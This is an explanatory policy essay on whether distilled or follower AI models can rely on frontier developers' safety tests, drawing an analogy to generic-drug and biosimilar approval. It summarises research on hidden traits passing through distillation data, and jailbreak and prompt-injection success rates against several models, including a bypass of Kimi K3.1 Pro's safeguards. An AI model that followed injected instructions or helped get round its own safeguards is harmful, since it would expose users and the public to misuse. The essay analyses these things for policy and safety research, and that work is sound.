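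Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to share a base model, meaning the same pre-trained weights. If a company distils Claude into its own model, hidden traits should mostly fail to pass, because the company does not have Claude's base weights. They could pass if a company starts from a leader's open weights and trains on outputs from the same model.

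Later work has confirmed the effect but found it fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* traces it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap training method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small add-on to them. The add-on's "rank" determines how complex a change it can make. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's instructions. In one setting, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the opening instruction used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no instruction. Its rate before training was 8.9%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Alibaba's Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

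Researchers disagree about whether two models must share a base for preferences to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between the open models Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats. The student built on Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the one built on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

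*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer much more often. Preferences passed in both directions between two models that cannot have started from the same weights, because they differ in size. Further experiments found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The models in these pairs had compatible tokenizers, the components that divide text into units, but a follower's tokenizer may not be compatible with the leader's.

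The amount and type of data may explain some of the disagreement. A million sequences is a hundred times as many as Nief and colleagues used, and Alibaba's alleged collection of exchanges with Claude was far larger. Those exchanges would also have been mostly ordinary language and code. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other work from 2026 in which hidden traits passed between model families through ordinary language. But followers also train on other data and use reinforcement learning, which could weaken anything their models picked up from the leader's.

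Skills can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the first model's answers to unrelated instructions. The copy's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a modified version of the experiment. A model from Nvidia's Nemotron family trained on the Qwen model's answers did not improve.

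The experiments mostly concern favourite animals and similar preferences, so they are indirect evidence about serious misconduct. They give a reason to test a distilled model for its teacher's known faults, which it might have inherited. Before crediting the distilled model with its teacher's good results, however, a regulator would need to know that it had inherited the good behaviour and that later training had preserved it, which the experiments don't establish.

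### Safeguards

Results about safeguards are the least likely to carry over, because they partly cover filters and user monitoring, which stay with the leader. A distilled model refuses harmful requests only to the extent that the follower has trained it to.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much safeguards can differ between models. AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on closed US models so that refusals would not lower the models' hacking scores. They reported no similar obstacle with K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. A regulator that relied on results for the US models' safeguards to judge K3's would have been wrong.

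Safeguards also vary among the leaders. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates were 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also found that protections weaken when attackers keep trying, so a low rate for one attempt does not mean a model will withstand repeated attempts.

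The gap is wider for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Across 15 different attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a 64.7% chance of following the hidden instructions at least once, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance, according to InternetUA. The two best Gemini 4 models had chances of 2.3% and 2.5%, with the Claude models close behind. K3.1 Pro matched a recent Claude model in general ability, but this did not predict how well it resisted these attacks.

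Testing a model only with direct harmful requests can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. If a follower reported only the first figure, its model would appear to match the best-protected models.

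Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, even accurate results about its refusals describe only the version that the developer released.

### What followers disclose about their own tests

A follower might test its models thoroughly and keep the results private, so outsiders can't conclude from a lack of published results that it did no testing. Leaders also withhold many of their own results.

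Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes an unusually frank section of Moonshot's launch announcement on how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. But the announcement was not a technical report, and nobody outside the company could check it until Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Struppek and colleagues reported independent tests five days later, though they examined the safeguards and not whether removing the data had reduced the model's hacking skill.

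*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This marginal-risk standard would allow an open model to hack as well as the best existing closed model, even though the open model's use is not monitored. The announcement came about a week after China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find security flaws, so regulation may have influenced the decision.

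DeepSeek published a safety evaluation with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, eight months after releasing the model. It tested for harmful answers and jailbreaks, and rated the model's safety on its own as moderate, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rated the model considerably safer when combined with DeepSeek's filtering system, which people who download the weights do not automatically get. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of filter models, in 2025. Other developers can use these filters, but they are not evidence of how Alibaba's main models behave.

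These disclosures show that at least some followers test, but they are too narrow to show that the testing is adequate, particularly for dangerous capabilities, where Moonshot's announcement covers only hacking. A follower could address this without publishing sensitive details by giving its full results to a regulator or letting outside evaluators examine the model. AISI and CAISI found weak safeguards in K3, but they also found less hacking ability than expected from its general scores, which suggests that outside tests can help a follower too.

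Tests on one version of a model also don't establish how the next version will behave. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro shares K3's base and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning. The July results for K3 are a useful starting point for assessing K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot changed the stage of training that most affects a model's tendencies and refusals.

### Which results carry over

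The maker of a generic drug must show bioequivalence, which means that the drug delivers the same molecule into the blood in much the same way as the original drug. For AI models, the conditions for relying on earlier tests depend on the type of result.

| Leader's result | When it applies to a follower's model | What testers must measure afresh |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | As a probable ceiling, if the follower's model is no more capable in general, has had no special training in that field, and runs with similar tools and computing power | A short test in the dangerous field itself; a full test if the model comes close to the leader's level or has had special training |
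| The model has a dangerous capability | As a warning that models of similar ability may have it | Whether the follower's model has it, and how strongly |
| The model rarely cheats or misbehaves | If the weights are identical and the model runs with similar instructions and tools | Tendencies of any retrained, distilled or independently trained model |
| The model has a harmful tendency | As a reason to look for the same fault, especially in a distilled model or one with the same base | Whether the follower's model has the fault |
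| The model's refusal training resists attack | If the weights are identical and nobody has modified them | Refusals after any further training |
| Filters and monitoring stop misuse | Only if the follower runs the same protections around the same model | The follower's complete system |
| A test method works, or an attack succeeds | As a method to try on any model | The result of using it on the follower's model |

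## What testing costs and how copying changes the incentive to test

A leader that tests a new model has to invent test methods, run them on the model, and delay the release in the meantime. A follower can often reuse a published method but still has to run it, because few of the leader's results apply to the follower's model. How much the delay hurts the leader depends on how its followers catch up.

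### Inventing test methods

A new test can require expensive materials. In July 2026 the evaluation company EquiStamp had a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy the flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, buying 41 flaws, the number in ExploitBench, would cost about $2 million to $4 million.

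Other methods mainly take skilled people's time. METR's RE-Bench, which tests whether models can do AI research, includes 71 attempts by human experts for comparison, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Each attempt could last up to eight hours, so the comparison may have taken more than 500 hours of expert work, which later users of the benchmark don't have to repeat.

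Anthropic spent about seven and a half months on one method for testing safeguards. In February 2026 it set out to build a way of finding jailbreaks that would match everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It succeeded in October with an automated system, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Knowing that the approach can work spares a follower some failed experiments, but the follower would still have to build its own system.

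### Running the tests

Most published figures on the cost of running tests come from benchmarks of general skill, but they give an idea of what a safety test of similar length would cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model. One run of PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

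A single run is a poor measure of reliability. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs. Repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the cost to about $320,000. Agent tests are also harder to scale down. Testers could run older benchmarks of fixed questions with a hundredth of the computing power and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agents, which work through many steps, the best reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

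Hacking tests have become more expensive because newer models keep getting better results the longer they work. Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the result. UK AISI then found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of short hacking tasks could be solved only with at least 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million. AISI expects week-long tasks to take billions.

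At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged for input to its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs $750. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost roughly $750,000. But many attempts would end sooner, and a developer can run its own model for less than it charges customers. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that the cost of running a given capability falls quickly once it exists, so a follower that tests later may also pay less.

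A developer that saves money on these tests also gets results that make its model look less dangerous. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time grew from about 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) express the same problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. Suppose a model's true level of danger is T, and testers report the highest level their tests detect. If the tests have the same detection rate, r, at every level, the chance that testers report a level no higher than y is e^(−r(T − y)). On average, they understate the danger by about 1/r, so halving the detection rate doubles the error.

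### Whether testing is cheap

Wilson (2024), an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, argued in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that mandatory tests would cost too little to slow innovation. Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release would cost about $235,000, or 0.3% of the estimated $78 million spent training GPT-4 and 0.12% of the $191 million spent training Google's Gemini. Wilson expected the share to fall as training became more expensive.

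In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's estimates to put the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. Testing costs have risen too, and the talk on evaluation costs suggests that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year. But $5 million of tests would be only 1% of the cost of a $500 million training run. Wilson's claim therefore holds for what a leading developer spends on running tests.

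A follower that saves on training spends a larger share of its budget on any given test. DeepSeek published a training cost of $5.6 million, a figure that US agencies dispute. Wilson's $235,000 would be about 4% of that, and a million dollars of tests would be 18%.

Axios reported that building benchmarks to probe models' security skills is becoming prohibitively expensive, and that outside evaluators often have to share a single connection to a model with strict limits on use. Some evaluators said they now get days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

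If the expense of running tests were the main obstacle, a developer could remove it with a small part of its training budget. Evaluators get only days, which suggests that developers are more concerned about delay than money. OpenAI had shown earlier signs of this concern, reportedly shortening its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike a good balance. Automation can shorten a review without weakening it, so a shorter review is not in itself evidence of a worse one.

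### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay is hard to measure because it consists of sales that a company never makes. A four-week test would use up almost a third of a leader's three-month head start over an independent follower.

In this invented example, a leader completes a model that will be obsolete 12 months later. The model earns $50 million a month while the leader has the market to itself, and $20 million a month once a follower arrives. Testing takes two months and costs $60 million, of which $36 million is for methods and $24 million is for running them. This total is deliberately much larger than the published running costs, so that money matters as well as time.

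Suppose the follower copies the released model and arrives four months after the release. If the leader skips testing, it earns $50 million a month for four months and $20 million a month for eight, a total of $360 million. If it tests, it releases the model in month two and the follower arrives in month six. The leader still has four months alone but only six months of shared sales before the model is obsolete, so it earns $320 million.

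Now suppose the follower works independently and arrives in month six whatever the leader does. The leader has six months alone and earns $420 million if it skips testing, but has only four months and again earns $320 million if it tests.

| How the follower arrives | Earnings without testing | Earnings with testing | Lost to delay | Test bill | Total cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model, four months after release | $360m | $320m | $40m | $60m | $100m |
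| Works independently, ready in month six | $420m | $320m | $100m | $60m | $160m |

Testing costs the leader less when the follower is a copier than when it develops independently. A copier has to wait for the release, so the leader keeps its full four months alone on the market, and each month of delay costs it a month of sales at the lower rate of $20 million. An independent follower keeps working during the tests, so each month of delay costs the leader $50 million.

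If the leader skips testing, it still earns $60 million less against the copier than against the independent follower. Copying therefore reduces both the reward for building the model and the cost of delaying it. Against the copier, a leader that cared only about profit would test if it expected the results to save it more than $100 million, for instance by preventing lawsuits or the loss of customers. Against the independent follower, the threshold would be $160 million. If the tests themselves cost only $1 million, the thresholds would be $41 million and $101 million, nearly all of it due to delay.

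Real followers combine copying with their own research. Suppose a follower could copy the model within four months of release, but would match it through its own research in month six. The leader's first two months of delay cost $20 million each, because they delay the copying too. Each further month costs $50 million, because the follower will match the model in month six even without the release. The leader could therefore afford a short round of tests much more easily than a long one.

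The example also assumes that the model becomes obsolete on a fixed date. If the model instead stayed useful for 12 months after its release, a delay would only postpone the leader's earnings when the rival is a copier, but would still cost the leader $60 million when the rival is an independent follower.

In these calculations, the copier does no testing. If it spent two months testing, it would arrive in month eight, and a leader that had tested would earn $380 million instead of $320 million. The copier's decision to skip testing therefore costs the leader $60 million, on top of any risk to the public.

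### When two developers watch each other

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model how two equal companies time their releases over two periods. Each company's product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns 1 per period for a company that has the market to itself. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, and the company pays L in liability. The harm to society may be much larger than L.

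A company that releases in the first period finds out whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. A company that waits can run private tests, which never flag a safe product as unsafe and detect an unsafe one with probability β. It can also learn from what happens to its rival, because the two products' risks are correlated to a degree ρ between 0 and 1. If only one company releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market, a share k, after the other enters.

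In most of the analysis, an early release loses money on average in the first period, so (1 − λ) − λL is negative. If tests are perfect, the companies would earn most together by waiting, because a test would reveal everything an early release would. But each company can gain by releasing first. If both periods count equally, the expected gain is the probability that both products are safe multiplied by the extra market share, k − ½.

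When that gain exceeds the expected first-period loss, each company releases early whatever the other does, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. When the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, a company releases early only if it expects its rival to, because the two would then split the market and the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this version of the race to the fear of missing out.

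Similar products make a race more likely. Suppose L is 1, the probability that a product is unsafe is 52%, and the first company keeps 60% of the market. The expected loss is 0.04. If the two products are always both safe or both unsafe, the gain from going first is 0.048, which exceeds the loss, so both companies rush. If the risks are independent, both products are safe only 23% of the time. The gain then falls to 0.023, which is less than the loss, and each company rushes only if it expects the other to.

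The opposite problem can arise when products are similar and tests are less accurate. Suppose the products are always both safe or both unsafe, they have a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 75% of unsafe products, and the first company keeps 55% of the market. According to the model's formulas, a company that goes first expects to earn 0.02, while a rival that watches expects 0.18. If both wait and rely on their tests, each expects about 0.07. The companies would earn more in total if one went first, but neither wants to. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

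A company that waits to see whether a competitor's released product is safe is also free-riding. The competitor is liable if the product turns out to be unsafe, while the company that waited learns the result for free. The evidence comes from real use, so the public bears much of the risk.

The probability that the products are unsafe largely determines which problem arises. If L is 1, both periods count equally, and the first company keeps 75% of the market, a race can occur when this probability is between 50% and 60%. From 60% to about 73%, companies may be too reluctant to go first. Above about 73%, neither company releases early, and competition makes no difference.

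"Insufficient" here means less than would maximize the companies' joint profit. If a catastrophe would do enormous damage and the two periods count equally, society does best when neither company releases early, so their reluctance to do so protects everyone else even though it costs the companies money.

With more accurate tests, a company no longer has a reason to wait and watch its rival, because it learns more from its own tests than from the rival's record. It may still have a reason to rush. In the model, a company with good tests becomes more eager to release early if its rival does.

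Choi and colleagues' model only partly applies to fast followers. In it, both companies have finished products from the start, so neither copies the other. Tests are free and their accuracy is fixed, so the model can't be used to determine whether copying leads a company to spend less on testing. Choi and colleagues leave investment in safety to later research. They also assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which is not true of open weights. If a follower's AI system differs from the leader's in its tendencies or safeguards, the correlation is weaker, so the follower learns less by watching the leader.

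Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) reached a similar conclusion about racing in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, though without a formal model. They argued that companies lose more by developing AI carefully when being first is valuable, but that being first may not be worth much. A late mover can free-ride on the front-runner's research, learn from its experience in the market and face clearer regulation. If those advantages are large, companies have less reason to hurry.

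Easy copying could ease the pressure to cut tests short because it makes a lead less valuable. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models as a way to reduce the advantage of going first. But copying also makes the lead smaller, and Askell and colleagues note that in a race with no finish line, companies have more reason to speed up when the gap between them is small. Copying could therefore either encourage or discourage testing overall. It is most likely to discourage testing where the leader also faces strong independent rivals, because those rivals keep working while the leader tests.

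### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but it dropped that approach in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

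Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends protections for the whole industry, but the company declines to commit to them on its own. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, as current.

The policy does promise a delay if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then hold back development and release for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a follower can end the leader's duty to wait just by catching up, whether or not it has tested anything.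 The requirement for clear evidence about competitors is also hard to meet when followers are only a few months behind.

Anthropic must keep testing even if it loses the lead, because it promises to publish a risk report with test results every three to six months, whatever its rivals do. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations. But losing the lead can change how much the company does in response to a bad result. Bova and colleagues identify this as a second way competition undermines testing, since developers may fail to act even on reliable results.

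OpenAI adopted its clause in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as the foundation of its approach, and its *Path to Astra* shows the company still applying it in September.

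These clauses have a reasonable purpose, which is to limit what a company loses if others fail to reciprocate. Askell and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more readily when that loss is small. But the company itself judges when the condition has been met, which weakens the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

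Leading developers sometimes accept delays even when rivals are close behind. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 and said that doing so hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's pause also keeps the new models away from developers that would distill them, so Anthropic loses less ground to followers that copy than to independent rivals.

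### The claim that a follower adds little risk

A follower can argue, as Moonshot did about Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, that its model adds little risk if equally capable models already exist. The argument has some merit, because withholding one more model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

The argument works only if the existing model is available to attackers on similar terms. A monitored closed model is not equivalent to an open-weight model with the same capabilities. A follower that compares only capabilities leaves out the safeguards that made the leader's release acceptable.

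The risk also depends on the number of models. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, each with a 10% chance of failing to stop a particular attacker. If the failures are independent, an attacker who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting help. That is about four times the risk from the first model alone, even though none of the later models is more dangerous than the first.

Leading developers use the same reasoning. Anthropic defines it as the argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', and acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant.

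A single company may have to treat its rivals' releases as unavoidable, but a government that regulates all of them does not. Without such a regulator, the argument can become circular: the follower cites the leader's model to justify its release, and the leader then cites the follower's release to justify weaker protections.

To show that its model adds little risk, a follower still has to test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. General scores are not enough, as the tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability showed.

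### Why followers should learn from a leader's tests

When a follower learns from a leader's tests, the public often benefits. In the invented example, a follower that can use the leader's methods pays $24 million for its tests instead of $60 million. The leader's work makes a second model safer if the follower would otherwise have skipped the tests, and saves society $36 million if the follower would have developed the same methods itself.

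Duplicate testing is already common. Hugging Face describes developers, academics and auditors paying separately to run the same benchmarks on the same models, because few publish detailed results that others could use. Choi and colleagues' model supports avoiding such repetition when two products are certain to be both safe or both unsafe. The second trial then reveals nothing new, so the companies earn as much in total when one goes first as when both do.

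The leader may still lose from sharing its methods. If they helped the copier in the example reach the market a month earlier, the leader would lose $30 million in sales. A leader that expected this might keep its methods secret or invest less in them. A period of exclusive use would help it recover its investment, but would also delay some of the benefit to everyone else.

The case for sharing is weaker when followers learn from a leader's release rather than its tests. A follower that waits to see how the leader's customers fare may discover a fault only after it has done harm, when a test could have revealed it beforehand.

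## How generic drugs are approved on another company's trials

### Copying a drug before 1984

Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a recent drug in the United States usually had to prove for itself that the drug worked. Since 1938, manufacturers had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 Congress required them to show that it was also effective. The FDA treated the first company's trial data as confidential and would not use them to approve a competitor's product. It accepted shorter applications for copies of drugs approved before 1962, but a company copying a later drug had to run its own trials or find published studies detailed enough to replace them, and few drugs had such studies.

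In 1984 a House of Representatives committee counted about 150 drugs approved after 1962 that were off patent but had no generic version. It called repeat trials wasteful, because the FDA already knew the answer, and unethical, because some sick patients would have to take a placebo instead of a treatment known to work. Repeating a safety test on an AI model does not deprive a patient of treatment, so only the objection about waste applies to AI, and only when the second test would produce the same result as the first.

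### The abbreviated application

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gave generic drugs a shorter route to approval, the abbreviated new drug application. The applicant names a reference drug that the FDA has already approved as safe and effective. The generic must have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form (such as a tablet) and route of administration (such as by mouth) (Lietzan, 2016, *The Myths of Data Exclusivity*). The FDA can allow an exception only if clinical data aren't needed to show that the changed version is safe and effective. Inactive ingredients can differ, as can a pill's size, shape and colour.

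The applicant must also show that the copy is bioequivalent to the reference drug, meaning that it delivers the active ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent. The FDA cannot require any other clinical data.

The applicant then has to show that it can make the drug reliably. Its application describes the ingredients, the production process and the checks on each batch, and the FDA may inspect the factory. Many generics are made in the same plants as the brand-name drugs, according to *How the FDA Ensures High-Quality Generic Drugs*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

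Finally, a generic drug must carry essentially the same label as the reference drug, apart from details such as the manufacturer's name and any uses still under patent. A company that relies on the original's approval must therefore also repeat its warnings. An AI follower that relied on a leader's safety results would likewise have to accept the unfavourable ones.

If the application meets these conditions, the FDA applies its earlier finding of safety and effectiveness to the copy. The generic company does not need to see the original trial data. It must still wait for any exclusivity period and patents to run out.

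A full application usually reports dozens of laboratory, animal and human studies. Before the FDA approved the blood thinners Xarelto and Eliquis, their makers had studied them in more than 130,000 patients. Lietzan estimates that a full application may cost more than $1 billion and a generic's abbreviated application no more than a few million. Estimates as high as a billion dollars usually include spending on drugs that failed. Generic companies avoid that spending by copying only drugs that succeeded.

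Patients and insurers benefit greatly from this saving. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health-policy institute, reports that generics and copies of biological drugs make up more than 90% of US prescriptions but only 13% of prescription drug spending.

US law also has an intermediate route, the 505(b)(2) application, for a company that wants to change an approved drug. The change might be a new use, a new route of administration or even a different form of the active ingredient. The company can rely on the earlier approval for whatever stays the same, but must support the changes with new clinical data where needed.

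### How the equivalence test works

A bioequivalence study usually involves a few dozen healthy volunteers. Each takes the copy and the reference drug in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. Researchers take blood samples after each dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The highest point on the curve is the peak concentration, and the area under the curve measures total exposure.

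For both measures, the researchers divide the copy's average (a geometric mean) by the reference drug's. A ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal. Because a small study gives only an estimate, they also calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The FDA's 2001 *Guidance for Industry* stated that this interval should usually fall entirely within 0.80 to 1.25. The agency issued a final update, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, in May 2026.

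The limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 0.80 is 1 divided by 1.25. At the limits, either the copy or the reference drug delivers a quarter more than the other. Statisticians use a logarithmic scale for this test, on which the limits are −0.223 and +0.223.

These invented results show how the rule works:

| Study | Best estimate of the ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
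| Copy A | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.04 | Pass |
| Copy B | 1.08 | 0.93 to 1.26 | Fail |
| Copy B, with twice as many volunteers | 1.08 | 0.97 to 1.21 | Pass |

Copy A probably delivers slightly less of the drug than the reference, but it passes because its whole interval lies within the limits. Copy B fails because its interval extends just past 1.25, even though its best estimate is well inside. The company has not shown that the difference is small enough, and it may need a larger study. If the best estimate and the variation between volunteers stayed the same, doubling the number of volunteers would narrow the interval enough for Copy B to pass.

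The rule requires the applicant to show that the products are similar enough, despite the uncertainty in its data. In an ordinary comparison, a company could run a tiny study, find no statistically significant difference and present the products as equal. Under this rule, a tiny study fails because its confidence interval is too wide. A copy whose true ratio is at or beyond either limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing on that measure. An AI follower that ran a few tests and found no significant difference from the leader's model would not meet this standard.

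*Comparing generic and innovator drugs* (2009), an FDA review of 2,070 studies of generics approved over 12 years, found that they differed from the original by an average of 4.35% for peak concentration and 3.56% for total exposure, according to GaBI Online's *FDA compared generic and innovator drugs*. In nearly 98% of the studies, total exposure differed by less than 10%. GaBI Online's *Data publication may address generics misperceptions* points out that the limits do not mean generics typically differ from the original by 20%. The review left out copies that never won approval, so it does not show how often companies fail.

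### Why a small study can replace large trials

The original trials showed how patients respond to a given dose of a particular molecule. If a copy puts the same molecule into the blood at nearly the same concentrations over time, patients should respond in the same way. The generic company therefore only has to test what its own product could change, which is how the pill releases the drug.

This reasoning works only if the drug's concentration in the blood is a good guide to its effect. For a skin cream or inhaled drug that acts directly on the skin or lungs, blood concentration may be a poor guide, so the FDA often asks for other evidence. It also sets tighter limits for some drugs, such as the blood thinner warfarin, because a small change in dose can cause serious harm.

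### Biosimilars

Biological drugs, or biologics, include antibodies and other large molecules made in living cells. Even batches from the same manufacturer vary slightly, so a competitor cannot make an exact copy. In 2010 Congress created a separate approval route for close copies, called biosimilars. A biosimilar must be "highly similar" to the original drug and have no clinically meaningful differences from it in safety, purity or potency.

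Companies have traditionally used different evidence for the two parts of this standard, according to an expert quoted by Outsourced Pharma (2025). They showed high similarity by comparing the products' structure and activity in the laboratory. To rule out meaningful differences, they measured drug levels in people, checked whether the biosimilar provoked harmful immune reactions, and often ran a comparative efficacy trial, in which some patients took the biosimilar and others the original.

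In the United States, a company that wanted pharmacists to be able to substitute its biosimilar without asking the doctor historically had to run additional "switching studies", in which patients alternated between the biosimilar and the original drug. The EU has no separate approval tier for substitution.

The extra evidence is expensive. The FDA estimated in October 2025 that a comparative efficacy trial takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average, several times as much as an entire generic application. By then it had approved 76 biosimilars, compared with more than 30,000 generics, and only about 10% of the biologics due to lose patent protection in the next decade had a biosimilar in development. Biologics are also harder to manufacture, so the cost of trials only partly explains why there are so few biosimilars.

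The FDA has begun to stop requiring some of these trials. In September 2025 it agreed for the first time to waive the efficacy trial for a biosimilar antibody, a version of Johnson & Johnson's Stelara, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA waives trial requirement for Stelera biosimilar*. A month later it proposed a general policy on such waivers in a draft guidance, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025). After a decade of reviewing biosimilars, the agency had concluded that laboratory comparisons generally detect differences between two products better than efficacy trials. Patients vary so much in their response to treatment that a trial can easily miss a small difference in the molecule.

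Mondaq's *FDA issues draft guidance with updated recommendations* explains that, under the draft, a laboratory comparison, a study of drug levels in people and an assessment of immune reactions may be enough. According to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars*, this applies only if scientists can characterise both products well, understand how the features they measure relate to the drug's effect, and run a meaningful study of drug levels. Products that act locally, such as injections into the eye, may still need an efficacy trial.

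The FDA has also stopped generally recommending switching studies. In March 2026 it proposed cutting some studies of drug levels, which it estimated could save a developer about $20 million. The same month, it withdrew its 2015 guidance on biosimilars as out of date. *US lowers the burden of comparative trials for biosimilars* (An, 2026), a Korean news article, reported that Sarah Yim, who runs the FDA's biosimilars office, presented the narrower use of efficacy trials at a conference in August.

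Biosimilar manufacturers support the October proposal, while PhRMA, the trade group for makers of original drugs, objects to it (Eglovitch, 2026, *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars*). Both sides have money at stake. *Biosimilars* (2026), an article in the GaBI Journal, calls the new approach a radical departure from international practice that treats complex biologics like simple generics. The claim about international practice is doubtful, since the Stelara waiver brought the FDA closer to the European and British regulators. But the warning about treating biologics like generics is reasonable, because laboratory tests can replace a trial only if scientists know which differences matter.

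### Which kind of copy a follower's model resembles

A follower that hosts a leader's open-weight model unchanged is closest to a generic manufacturer. It can prove that its weights are the same as the leader's by comparing the two files bit for bit, which is easier than a drug company proving that its active ingredient is the same. A regulator could then accept earlier results about the weights and test only the follower's complete system.

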